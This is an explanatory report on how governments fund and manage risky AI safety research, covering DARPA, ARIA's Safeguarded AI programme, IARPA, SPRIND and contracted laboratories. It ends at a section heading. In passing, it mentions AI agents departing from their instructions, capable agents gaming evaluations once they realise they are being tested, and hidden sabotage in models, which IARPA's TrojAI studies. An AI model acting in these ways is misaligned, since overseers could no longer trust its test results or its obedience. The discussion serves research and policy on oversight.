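# How governments fund high-risk AI safety research and bring it into use

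## What does it mean for a government to take technical risk for others?

Governments fund much research that no single company would, now including research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in this field look for ways to understand, test and restrain AI systems before they cause serious harm. Much of this work may fail. For example, a method that explains the behaviour of a small model may not explain that of a large one. A public body that funds the work anyway, and accepts the loss if it fails, takes on technical risk, which is the chance that nobody can make a method work. This is separate from the risk that nobody will want to use it.

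The sponsor is the public body that pays and bears the loss. The developer builds the capability with the sponsor's money, or supplies the AI models the work depends on. The user is the agency, operator or company that would use the finished capability. One organisation can fill two of these roles. For example, a defence ministry may sponsor a tool and then use it, and an AI company may supply models to a project and later adopt its results.

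The sponsor hopes to get a safety-critical AI capability, meaning a tool or method whose failure could cause serious harm, or which exists to prevent such harm from AI systems. One example is a method for interpreting models. *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), defines interpretability as the science of making an AI system's behaviour, decisions and effects understandable to people. An interpretability method might trace a wrong answer to the part of the model that produced it. Another example is formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that its code meets a written specification. Engineers might want such a proof for the software that confines an AI agent to the files it is allowed to touch. A third example is a test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack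 or make a biological weapon.

### Why useful research goes without funding

The standard explanation comes from Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which treats research as the production of information and gives several reasons why a market would produce too little of it. Investors hold back because nobody can predict the output from the inputs. The producer keeps only part of the value, because using information tends to reveal it and because staff carry it to other firms. Information also costs almost nothing to reuse, so any price above zero shuts out people who would have benefited. Finally, buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay.

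Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research. In his example, tests show that a certain metal resists heat. An inventor who then examines related metals is also using that discovery, but a patent law that charged him for it would be impossibly complicated. Interpretability research has the same problem. If one laboratory shows which internal mechanism produces a certain behaviour in its model, other laboratories can look for the same mechanism in theirs without paying for the discovery.

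Secrecy is a poor way to stop rivals from copying research. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of US government support for computing, notes that rivals are partway to reproducing a result once they learn it is possible, and that people tend to trust results less when the method is hidden. For a safety tool, the loss of trust may be the bigger problem, because a regulator has little use for an assurance it cannot inspect.

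The same study counts technical standards, such as the thread sizes of nuts and bolts, among the goods that markets undersupply. Every firm gains when all firms use one standard, but designing one and giving it away may not be profitable for any single firm. A shared test for dangerous capabilities is similar, because its results are most useful when testers apply it to every developer's models. Unlike a thread standard, a test can become less reliable once it is published. Test questions leak into training data, and DARPA warns that capable agents may game an evaluation once they learn they are in one.

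Private spending can become lopsided, as it has in transport. *Applying ARPA-I*, the Federation of American Scientists' primer on a US research agency for transport infrastructure, reports that the United States invests more than 50 times as much in research on vehicles as in research on the infrastructure they run on. Car buyers pay for a better car, but the benefits of a better road are largely public, and road ownership is split among cities, counties, states and others.

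DARPA describes a gap of this kind in AI for national security. Military and intelligence users need systems that work where lives are at stake, act faster than people can supervise and meet strict certification rules. DARPA argues that because these problems promise no immediate commercial return, they are not private industry's main concern and remain underfunded. The argument fits Arrow's theory, but DARPA is justifying its own programme and gives no figures, a common weakness. In *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, Tassey (2005) complained that analysts define underinvestment poorly and seldom measure it. He attributed underinvestment to complexity, timing and economies of scale and scope, as well as the spillover of benefits to others.

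Companies can also spend too much. The National Research Council describes firms that redesign a product to take a rival's customers while adding little for consumers, crowd into the same few promising fields, or pay heavily to finish slightly ahead. It concludes that such waste probably does not overturn the general case for public funding, but makes the choice of what to fund more important. An AI company already has reason to pay for safety work that protects its products or reassures its customers, so a sponsor adds little by funding the same work. The sponsor's money does more where the benefit falls mostly on people other than the company's customers.

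### One tool, twenty users

Suppose a tool that detects when an AI agent has departed from its instructions would cost $20 million to develop and has a 10% chance of working. If it works, it will be worth $30 million to each of 20 users, including hospitals, power companies and government agencies. Each user's expected benefit is therefore 10% of $30 million, or $3 million.

| Who pays | Cost | Expected benefit to those who pay | Expected gain or loss |
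|---|---|---|---|
| One user | $20m | $3m | –$17m |
| Seven users together | $20m | $21m | +$1m |
| All twenty together | $20m | $60m | +$40m |

One user alone is right to decline, but all twenty together should accept, since each would pay $1 million for an expected benefit of $3 million. But if the finished tool is easy to copy, each user does even better by letting the others pay. Any seven could fund it without the rest, at about $2.9 million each, and the other thirteen would get the tool for free.

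A developer might instead build the tool at its own expense and sell it. If it could charge each of the twenty users the full $30 million, it would expect $60 million and go ahead. If the first buyer's copy spreads to the others, the developer makes only one sale and expects $3 million. To cover its outlay on average, it would need seven sales at the full price, but buyers can't tell beforehand how well the tool will work for them.

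A sponsor avoids this problem because it can count the benefit to all twenty users without having to charge them for it. It pays the $20 million and, if the tool works, can let everyone use it.

### Pooling and spreading the loss

Even a sponsor that reasons this way will lose its $20 million nine times out of ten. It can reduce the risk of ending up with nothing by funding many projects. If ten projects each have a 10% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Raising that chance to 90% takes 22 projects. The average return per dollar stays the same, but the actual return becomes much less uncertain. If each of the ten projects is like the tool above, they cost $200 million in total, and a single success is worth $600 million to the users.

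Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that one success can justify many failures at an agency modelled on DARPA, which makes such an agency hard to evaluate within a period that matters to politicians. If a sponsor funded ten sound projects, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success, all ten would fail about a third of the time, and an outsider could not easily tell bad luck from bad judgement.

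Ten projects that each have a 10% chance of success give a 65% chance of at least one success if their outcomes are independent. The chance is lower if they all rest on one assumption, such as a theory of how models store information. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each project has a 20% chance of success if it is true and none if it is false, each project still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance of at least one success falls to about 45%, and adding more projects of the same kind can't raise it above 50%. AI safety projects may well be linked in this way, since many of them study the same few models. In that case, funding rival approaches improves the odds more than funding more teams to pursue the same one.

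Large companies can also pool projects. Arrow noted that a corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurance company, though he thought this an imperfect solution. Governments have a further advantage, which Arrow and Robert Lind described in 1970. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes their argument that the cost of bearing a public risk becomes insignificant because the government spreads the risk across a very large number of people, not because it pools investments. A $200 million loss comes to $2 each for 100 million taxpayers.

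*A note on the arrow-lind theorem* lists two conditions of the theorem that matter here: the project's returns must be unrelated to people's other income, and each person's share must shrink towards zero as the number of people grows. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* argues that governments have mistakenly applied the result broadly to public projects, when it holds only for risks independent of the wider economy. For AI safety, the condition about shares may matter more. Taxpayers can split the money lost on a failed project, but if people wrongly believe a safety tool works, every hospital that relied on it may suffer the full harm.

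The best figures on past returns to public research cover whole agencies over decades. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) tracked US productivity after large and mostly unexpected changes in research budgets since the Second World War. They estimate returns of 140 to 210 percent on non-defence research, with the productivity gains becoming clear only after 8 to 15 years. Their results for defence research are inconclusive. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy may limit the spread of defence research, and that more of its funding goes to product development by businesses. *AI Forge* is a defence programme, but it pays university teams for foundational work, which is closer to what the non-defence budgets funded. The estimates measure productivity, and a safety tool that prevents an accident may have no visible effect on productivity.

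### Risks a sponsor can and cannot take on

Technical risk is the easiest kind to take over, because the loss if a project fails is mostly money already spent. The risk that too few people will use the result is harder to take over. If only six of the twenty users in the example would adopt a working tool, the expected benefit drops to $18 million and the project no longer covers its cost. A sponsor can ask users early what they would accept, or promise to buy the result itself, but it cannot make a hospital change its routines.

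A sponsor can take on the risk that the work will cost more than expected. In the example, the attempt is not worthwhile for the twenty users together if it costs more than $60 million. But a sponsor that agrees to pay whatever the work costs gives the developer less reason to keep costs down. Arrow compared this to fire insurance, which weakens the owner's motive to prevent fires. Insurers respond by leaving part of the loss with the owner, and a sponsor can likewise ask the developer to pay a share of the cost.

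Misuse is a different kind of risk because the people it harms usually haven't signed any agreement. The materials used to create a test for dangerous biological knowledge could teach some of that knowledge, and a method that locates a model's safeguards could help someone remove them. Funding the research does not transfer this risk to the sponsor, but the sponsor can limit who sees the results or decline to fund the work.

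The balance among these risks shifts as a project matures. Engineers measure maturity in technology readiness levels, which run from 1, where a basic principle has been observed, to 9, where the technology has been proven in operation. An interpretability method that has explained one behaviour of a small model in a laboratory would be at about level 3 or 4. The Federation of American Scientists considers an agency like DARPA best suited to the broad middle, between research that yields only papers and technology that needs only full-scale rollout.

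Many projects die in the valley of death, the gap after research money ends and before any user's budget begins. *Taking Technical Risks*, by Branscomb and Auerswald, describes it from the innovator's side, as the gap between showing that a concept is sound under controlled conditions and making the technology ready for the market. A diagram from KTDRR, a US centre that studies how disability research reaches practice, puts universities and federal laboratories on one side of the valley and industry on the other, and shows a hundred times more money on the industry side. Most US funding between invention and innovation comes from individual investors, corporations and the federal government rather than venture capital, according to SSTI's summary of a later report by Branscomb and Auerswald.

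Transition is the handover of a research result to an organisation that will finish, buy, run or maintain it. Transition rates vary widely with the programme and the method of counting. For verified software, maintenance can be the harder part, because a change to the code may require a new proof, and somebody has to pay for that long after the research has ended.

### Three ways to pay for the attempt

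A dedicated research agency is a public funder set up to support projects that may well fail. DARPA is the model for the others, including IARPA, which serves the US intelligence agencies, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The work is largely chosen by programme managers, temporary officials who design, fund, change and stop programmes. Azoulay and colleagues report that DARPA's programme managers typically serve three to five years and can pick developers without outside peer review. Because the agency pays for the work, it bears most of the loss if a project fails. In the United States, the developer usually keeps the rights to its inventions and the government receives a licence to use them, though some agreements set their own terms.

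An outside organisation, often a university or a non-profit company, runs a contracted laboratory for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement. Fieldhouse and Mertens give the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory as an example. The sponsor sets the laboratory's purpose and agrees its programme of work, while the laboratory's own scientists have a large say in what is worth trying. The sponsor covers the costs whether or not a project succeeds. The agreement settles who owns the results, and the government normally secures broad rights to use them. Much of the value also lies in what the permanent staff know, and they can go on maintaining a test or a piece of software after the first project ends.

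Ordinary procurement starts from a need that a user has put in writing. Suppliers compete to meet it under general purchasing rules or a faster arrangement. One such arrangement in the US is the other transaction agreement, which is exempt from most of those rules and is often used to pay for prototypes. The supplier generally keeps technology it developed with its own money, and the buyer gets a product or a licence. Who bears a loss depends on the contract. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, the economist Charles Hitch recalled that before the Second World War the US Army Air Corps ran contests in which companies built aircraft prototypes with their own funds, and the losers were not repaid. Once a new design cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, no company could take that risk, so the Air Force began choosing among drawings and covering the winner's costs. Hitch wrote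 that companies promised too much and that the Air Force tended to favour the optimistic ones.

The models overlap in practice. National laboratories take money from research agencies, and DARPA uses other transaction agreements too. The kind of contract is therefore a poor guide to which model a government is using, and a better one is who decides what to attempt.

### Capture

The public body that decides can also be captured, meaning that its choices steadily shift towards one group's interest and away from its public purpose. A sponsor of AI safety research could be captured by AI companies or by user agencies, and DARPA consulted both when it drew up the *AI Forge* agenda. Such consultation is a normal way to learn what is possible and what people need, and does not prove capture.

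A sponsor that depends on one AI company for access to its most advanced model might come under pressure from that company. For example, the company might readily grant access for interpretability research but raise difficulties whenever a team proposes a dangerous-capability test that could delay a product. After a few rounds, the sponsor's staff might stop proposing such tests, even though nobody has forbidden them.

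A user can push the choice in the other direction, towards its own immediate needs. Suppose one of the twenty users from the earlier example also wants a custom tool that would cost $20 million, is certain to work, and would be worth $25 million to that user and nothing to anyone else. The shared tool has an expected gain of $40 million across all the users, while the custom tool has a gain of $5 million. But if the sponsor pays, this user would get $25 million from the custom tool and can expect only $3 million from the shared one. It therefore has a strong reason to press for the custom tool, and it can truthfully tell the sponsor that the project will succeed.

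## How does a dedicated research agency run projects that may well fail?

In a dedicated research agency, the programme manager, rather than a committee, decides what to attempt and when to stop. Committees tend to choose proposals that nobody dislikes, and a project with a one-in-ten chance of success usually has critics.

### The programme manager

DARPA and ARPA-E, its counterpart in the US Department of Energy, can hire programme managers outside the usual civil-service rules, which lets them recruit quickly and pay more. Azoulay and colleagues write that DARPA staff look for talented researchers in the course of their own work and encourage them to apply. Recruits come from universities, companies and other parts of government.

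ARIA appoints its programme managers, whom it calls programme directors, for three years, with a possible two-year extension. In *Term-limited by design* (2026), ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, recalls from her time at DARPA that a time limit forces people to be decisive. Short terms also bring in new ideas and keep managers from building permanent empires. The drawback is that the person who designs a programme may leave well before it ends. An ARPA-E programme director may spend up to 18 months of a 36-month contract on the design, and the projects then typically run for three years.

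A programme manager needs permission to start a programme but has wide freedom to run it. At DARPA, programme managers report to an office director, who reports directly to the head of the agency. The US non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy compares six such agencies in *Internationale benchmark van gecoördineerde onderzoeksprogramma's* (2026), written for the Dutch government as it considers setting up its own, and finds the same pattern in most of them. It warns that an agency reverts to conventional grant-making when committees take decisions back from programme managers.

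### The Heilmeier questions

Before launching a project, the manager has to defend the idea to the agency's leaders. DARPA uses a list of questions named after George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. The table shows invented answers to these questions for the tool described earlier, which would detect when an AI agent has departed from its instructions.

| Heilmeier question | Possible answer |
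|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Warn an operator when an AI agent stops following its instructions |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Staff read samples of the agent's logs and miss most departures |
| What is new, and why might it work? | The tool looks for warning signs inside the model as well as in its output |
| Who cares? | Twenty users, who would each gain $30 million |
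| What are the risks? | The warning signs may differ from one model to the next |
| What will it cost, and how long will it take? | $20 million over three years |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | After one year, catch 60% of staged departures in a small model; after three years, catch 95% in a large one |

The exams at the end make it possible to stop a failing project. If the manager had promised only to "improve understanding of AI agents", almost any result would count as progress. According to Renaissance Philanthropy, the usual faults at this stage are a problem that is too broad, measures that no result could fail, and no believable route to a user.

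Azoulay and colleagues give an example of a specific target from ARPA-E. In 2010 the agency started a grid electricity storage programme that would fund only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, far below the cost of storage at the time. The figure later became the benchmark for the whole industry. A safety programme could set a similar target, such as a maximum cost for proving a thousand lines of code correct.

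### Competing teams and milestones

Once the agency approves a programme, the manager invites proposals. Most research funders rank proposals by the average score of expert reviewers, which favours ideas that few reviewers object to. DARPA's managers can skip outside review, while ARPA-E, which faces more political scrutiny, collects reviews but lets its directors overrule them. In one ARPA-E programme, more than half of the 22 proposals the director chose had scores too low to win under a simple ranking. The same was true of about half of all the projects ARPA-E funded from 2009 to 2015. Reviewers also disagreed more about the chosen projects than about those a ranking would have selected. This is consistent with directors taking more technical risk, though disagreement among reviewers measures that risk only indirectly.

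Managers also help form the teams. ARPA-E directors introduce academics to possible commercial partners, and DARPA managers seem to go further. For ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, the manager Robert Taylor gave the work to a group he thought would fit together well, and passed over the large defence company Raytheon.

A programme usually begins with several teams trying different approaches, then drops the weaker ones. SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for disruptive innovation, does this through staged competitions. In one case described by Renaissance Philanthropy, a team could receive about €0.7 million in the first year, €1.5 million in the second and €2.5 million in the third. If SPRIND started with nine teams, kept four for the second year and two for the third, it would spend €17.3 million, compared with €42.3 million for keeping all nine for all three years.

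Teams at DARPA and ARPA-E report their progress every quarter. ARPA-E's directors often revise milestones, budgets and deadlines in response, and they extend projects more often than they cut them. Projects with good ratings tend to get more money, and those that miss major milestones are far more likely to end early. Renaissance Philanthropy notes that money from a cancelled project usually goes to a stronger one in the same programme. Because managers keep the budget, they find it easier to stop a project but have little reason to close a whole programme.

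Agencies disagree about how strictly to use milestones, and DARPA has changed its practice several times. In the 1960s and 1990s it tended to fund good people and give them freedom. Heilmeier, and later Tony Tether, who led the agency from 2001, relied more on reviews that a project had to pass to continue. Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by half, though his shift towards military applications may explain the fall just as well as his milestones do.

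Some evidence supports the looser approach. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity, funds biologists for their general promise and lets them change direction. An earlier study by Azoulay and others found that these biologists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants tied them to set aims. In the DARPA model, the programme manager has the freedom to explore that the institute gives its scientists, so the quality of the research depends heavily on how good the manager is.

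### What the power to stop is worth

Suppose an agency is considering whether to fund a method for proving that software meets its specification. Phase 1 costs £2 million and reveals whether the idea works. Phase 2 costs £18 million and turns the idea into a usable tool. The idea has a 20% chance of working, and a working tool would be worth £80 million to the public.

| Policy | Result if the idea works (20%) | Result if it fails (80%) | Expected result |
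|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to both phases at the start | +£60m | –£20m | –£4m |
| Stop after a bad phase 1 | +£60m | –£2m | +£10.4m |

The research is the same in both rows. The £14.4 million difference comes from an 80% chance of saving the £18 million cost of phase 2. An agency that has to commit to both phases should turn the project down, while one that can stop after phase 1 should take it.

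An agency that can stop a project after phase 1 can also try ideas that a funder committed to both phases would be right to refuse. If both phases are committed, an idea needs at least a 25% chance of working to cover its cost. If the agency can stop after phase 1, a chance of just over 3% is enough, because a failure costs only £2 million.

The expected gain depends on the manager stopping failed ideas after phase 1. If the manager lets half of them through to phase 2, perhaps because the milestones are vague or the team is persuasive, the expected gain falls from £10.4 million to £3.2 million. If more than about 72% get through, the project loses money on average. But rejecting a working idea after phase 1 forgoes £62 million, the value of the tool minus the cost of phase 2, so a cheap first test that often misses good ideas can lose more than it saves.

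A good phase 1 doesn't always justify phase 2 either. Suppose the idea works, but by then there is an 80% chance that an AI company will soon release an equally good tool. Paying for phase 2 would make a difference only in the other 20% of cases, so the agency should stop, because phase 2 would cost £18 million and add only £16 million in expected value.

### Where the model fits

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the model suits only research with a clear mission that managers can break down into measurable goals. They doubt that it would suit the BRAIN Initiative, a US programme to transform understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. Interpretability research has a similar difficulty. An agency could set a milestone for predicting when an AI model will give a false answer, but it would struggle to set one for understanding the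 AI model.

The technology should also be at an early stage, with much room to improve. Azoulay and colleagues describe progress as an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as a technology matures. They think the model suits technologies near the start of the curve, after someone has found a new concept but before many people have worked on it. Research with no practical use in view is too early for the model, and small improvements to existing products are too late.

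Finally, they look for obstacles that keep good ideas from reaching the market. New energy technologies need a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers from the start. In medicine, by contrast, a small company can take a drug through early trials and expect a larger one to buy it, so an agency is needed less. Both situations occur in AI safety. A company may readily buy a tool that stops its chatbot from insulting customers, but a proof that protects the public from another company's agent has no obvious buyer.

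Even where the model fits, its freedoms carry risks. Giving managers discretion makes the agency depend on the talent of a few people. Managers also serve short terms, which weakens accountability because a failed programme may not affect their next job. Researchers also have to trust managers with unpublished ideas. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that flexible hiring, open-ended programme design, discretion over projects and active management work best together, so an agency that copies only one may get disappointing results. They add that nobody had tested this when they wrote.

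### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme shows how the model works in AI safety, and what happens when a programme's assumptions change. It aimed to give AI systems the kind of safety guarantee that people expect of nuclear power stations and passenger aircraft. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, published its thesis in February 2024. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a revised version. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported the plan on 11 April.

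The guarantee was to come from a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let other AI agents act only within agreed limits. For an electricity grid, experts would first build a mathematical model and write down the limits, such as a maximum chance of a blackout. An AI system would then propose a way to balance the grid, with evidence that it met those limits. A separate program would check the evidence, and the gatekeeper would block any action that lacked it.

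The original plan had three parts. The first would build the language and software for writing the models and checking the evidence. The second would adapt frontier AI (the most capable AI available) to help experts build the models and train safe autonomous systems. The third would test the whole method in real settings such as energy and clinical trials. ARIA wanted several academic groups with overlapping strengths for the theory, but described the machine-learning part as a "single effort". The programme therefore had no rival approaches to compare in machine learning, the part that turned out to be most exposed to progress elsewhere.

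The other parts went ahead. A call for software developers in early 2025 offered £14.2 million and was expected to fund three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). One project testing applications, announced by the University of Oxford (2025), aimed to provide mathematical guarantees for AI tools that manage business processes. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

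In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning work, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple describes the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had told colleagues that he would probably select no team, because he now expected frontier models to acquire many of the required abilities without ARIA's help. He had not realised he could still cancel the selection. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call.

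The reason was the speed of AI progress. Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed the same. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning, nearly a third of the programme's budget, into the software tools.

ARIA made a second cancellation in 2026. It had planned another round of funding for applications in physical systems such as energy and transport, but dropped it in favour of cybersecurity. Existing projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA said on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it might extend a few that had done exceptionally well.

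After almost three years, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann took over as programme director. She had helped run the programme from the beginning, which reduced the loss of knowledge that short terms can cause. The contracts for the software tools stayed the same.

In May 2026 Ammann's new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* set out the revised plan. AI agents now write software far faster than people can check it, and she wants the same agents to produce proofs that the software is correct. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a small, trusted program can often check it quickly. For example, an AI system might search for a certificate that a controller keeps a power grid stable. The certificate is a compact mathematical object that exists only if the controller has that property. People then have to trust the checker, but not the AI system that found the certificate.

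A proof also depends on its specification. If the specification omits a type of attack, the software can meet it and still be unsafe. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort on getting specifications right as AI takes over the search for proofs, so part of the programme funds ways for people to write specifications and find gaps in them.

The first applications are in cybersecurity, where DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that formally verified software could withstand expert attackers. A call in May 2026 offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building verified software. It also offered £2 million to £3 million to a separate team that would try to break into it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The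 call has reopened and its next deadline is 31 October 2026. The whole programme is due to end in 2027.

### What the change of plan shows

The cancellation is a good example of the power to stop. The expected value of the machine-learning work fell because somebody else was likely to do it anyway, as with the AI company that releases its own tool, even though the work had not failed. ARIA cancelled after only a few conversations, before it signed contracts. A funder that had to send the change through several committees might have selected a team just because the competition was already under way.

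Even so, Dalrymple decided late to stop the competition. He had privately come to doubt it while teams were preparing their applications, and those teams lost their work. He also needed a colleague to tell him that he could stop. ARIA's rules allowed it, but scheduling a review in advance to decide whether to continue would have been safer.

The original forecast fared less well, because within two years of the first thesis, frontier models had made a large part of the plan look unnecessary. The Heilmeier questions cover how people do something today, but those running a programme in a fast-moving field must also estimate what others will be able to do by the time it finishes. ARIA could have built this into its milestones, for example by testing the latest commercial models every six months on the tasks it planned to fund.

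ARIA said its conviction in the vision was unchanged, but its goals and assumptions have changed along with its method. The first thesis set out a hope of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely and has turned to making society more resilient. ARIA also says events have disproved an assumption behind the applications work, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Better mathematics could not have made these forecasts correct, because they were about politics and business.

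The new plan is less likely to fail for the same reason as the old one. A specialised AI model competes with the next frontier model, whereas a proof checker becomes more useful as frontier models get better at finding proofs. But the plan still assumes that frontier developers won't build good verification tools for themselves. If they do, ARIA's toolkit could lose much of its value. Ammann also acknowledges that the benefit depends on how reliable AI systems remain as they advance, and asks whether it is safe to assume that people will still be able to steer them in 2030.

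### ARIA's legal freedoms

ARIA's legal design helped it change course so quickly. The ARIA Act 2022 set it up as a public body at arm's length from government, and ministers cannot direct its individual funding decisions. Renaissance Philanthropy reports that ARIA is also exempt from certain UK procurement rules and has had flexibility in hiring from the start. A programme director can therefore choose an unusual team or contract without having to fit it into a standard purchasing process.

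ARIA is also exempt from the UK's freedom of information law. The exemption protects researchers who share early ideas and saves a small staff from handling requests. It also means the public knows about the cancelled phase mainly from what ARIA chose to publish. Dalrymple's interview was candid, but nobody outside the agency can use the law to obtain the messages or assessments behind the decision to cancel. DARPA and IARPA have no such blanket exemption, although both can withhold some material and some of IARPA's work is classified.

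Parliament still controls ARIA through its budget, and a board oversees its work. The government gave it £800 million for its first four years, and its yearly budget is due to rise from £220 million to £400 million by 2029/30. By design, the government can use these controls to judge the agency as a whole but cannot easily interfere with a single project. The arrangement therefore depends on ARIA's directors choosing projects well, and outsiders would have little warning if they chose badly.

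### Four agencies compared

DARPA, IARPA, ARIA and SPRIND all rely on programme managers or a close equivalent, but each agency's legal position and users affect what those managers can do. The table draws mainly on Renaissance Philanthropy's comparison, whose figures are approximate.

| | DARPA | IARPA | ARIA | SPRIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Part of the US Department of Defense | Part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | UK public body at arm's length from ministers | Company owned by the German federal government |
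| Budget | Billions of dollars a year | A few hundred million dollars a year | £220m a year, rising to £400m | About €1bn over ten years |
| Main ways to pay | Contracts, grants, prizes and other transaction agreements | Research contracts under standard purchasing rules | Flexible contracts and grants | Staged competitions and investments in companies |
| Main basis for stopping | Milestones and staged cuts | Independent tests against set measures | Director's review of progress | Selection between stages |
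| Expected user | Armed forces | Intelligence agencies | Varies by programme | Mostly companies and their customers |

IARPA is the strictest about evidence. It often reserves a substantial share of a programme's budget for an independent team that checks the developers' results, as in TrojAI, its programme on hidden sabotage in AI models. A typical programme costs $20 million to $50 million over three to five years, and a manager commonly runs about two at once. Many managers need security clearances, which limits whom IARPA can recruit.

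Ordinary public-sector rules can slow an agency down, as they did SPRIND in its early years, when it had to follow public pay limits and seek approval from ministries. A 2023 law, the SPRIND Freedom Act, gave it more room to hire and invest, but it must still structure its support carefully to comply with European Union rules on state aid. It may require private investors to contribute money too. When inventors keep their rights, the government receives a free licence to use the result.

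DARPA and IARPA can name their likely users at the start, because they sit inside departments that need the technology. ARIA and SPRIND fund work across many fields and have to find a user for each programme. They can therefore pursue a safety tool that no ministry has requested, but they can also more easily fund one that nobody adopts.

Renaissance Philanthropy based its comparison on documents and on interviews that included former agency staff. It aimed to describe how the agencies work and did not evaluate their programmes' results. Its warning about committees therefore reflects the judgement of experienced people, many of whom have worked under this model, rather than a comparison of results.

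### Evidence on results

The best figures are for ARPA-E, because it gave researchers access to its internal data. In a 2018 study, Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti compared ARPA-E awards with similar awards from other parts of the Department of Energy. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the ARPA-E awards led to patents more often and to publications at least as often. They were also more likely to lead to both, which fits the idea that the model combines scientific discovery with practical invention.

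The comparison doesn't prove that programme managers caused the difference, because ARPA-E did not make its awards at random and may choose projects that are easier to patent. Patents are also a poor measure of success in AI safety research, where a sponsor may want developers to give a tool away.

The figures above on overruled reviewers and cancelled projects come from Goldstein and Michael Kearney's study of how ARPA-E manages its projects. They found that poorly rated projects were more likely to end early, so the agency does use its power to stop projects. They could not observe what the cancelled projects would have achieved with more money, so they could not tell from the records whether ARPA-E cancels too many.

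The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed ARPA-E in 2017, and their committee thought the agency needed to rethink its programme for taking technology to market. Azoulay and colleagues wrote a year later that ARPA-E, first funded in 2009, had yet to produce a success on the scale of DARPA's internet or GPS. All four had worked on the review, two as committee members and two as consultants, and one of them, Goldstein, was also an author of the studies described here. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one small group of researchers. There is even less evidence on DARPA, because it has rarely opened its archives to academics.

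The main difficulty is that the most important successes are very rare, and better access would not change that. Suppose each programme at a good agency costs $30 million and has a 1% chance of a breakthrough worth $5 billion. The expected benefit is $50 million, so each programme gains $20 million on average. At a bad agency with the same costs, the chance is 0.5%, and each programme loses $5 million on average.

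After 50 programmes, the good agency has about a 60% chance of having produced no breakthrough, and the bad one has a 78% chance. If an auditor began by thinking that an agency was equally likely to be good or bad, 50 failures in a row should make the auditor only 56% confident that it is bad. One or more breakthroughs in those 50 programmes should make the auditor only 64% confident that it is good. Even after 300 programmes without a breakthrough, which would take 30 years at ten programmes a year, there would be about an 18% chance that the agency was good.

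An auditor can learn faster from events that happen often. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that agencies vary how long directors serve, how often projects are reviewed, how long they run and how much funding they get, and compare the results. For example, an agency could review half of its new projects every three months and the other half every six. Within a few years it would know which group ended failing projects sooner, and how much money that had freed for other projects.

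## What can a contracted laboratory do that other suppliers cannot?

A contracted laboratory can employ experts for decades and give them access to secrets that an ordinary supplier would rarely see. Some AI safety work needs this continuity, which a dedicated research agency lacks because its managers and teams are temporary. For example, to test whether an AI model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, a sponsor needs experts who understand such weapons, hold security clearances and can repeat the test on each new model.

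### Three legal forms

The United States has three main forms of contracted laboratory, and one laboratory can fit two of them. A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is a research organisation that a university, non-profit or company runs to meet a government agency's long-term need. For example, Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute for the Department of Defense. A university-affiliated research centre (UARC), such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, is part of a university and has a similar long-term relationship with the Department of Defense.

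In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and pays an outside organisation to run it. Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories work this way, including Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons. All 16 are also federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs).

| | FFRDC | UARC | Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory |
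|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site | The operator or the government | Usually the university | The government |
| Who employs the staff | The operator | The university | The operator |
| Who sets the work | The sponsor sets the mission and agrees tasks with the centre | The Department of Defense sets the core subjects, and the university may seek other research money | The sponsor sets the mission and approves the programme, much of which the scientists propose |

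In all three forms, the staff work for the operator, not the government, so the operator can hire and pay people outside civil-service rules. However, the sponsor can refuse to cover costs it thinks are unreasonable.

### The bargain in the federal rules

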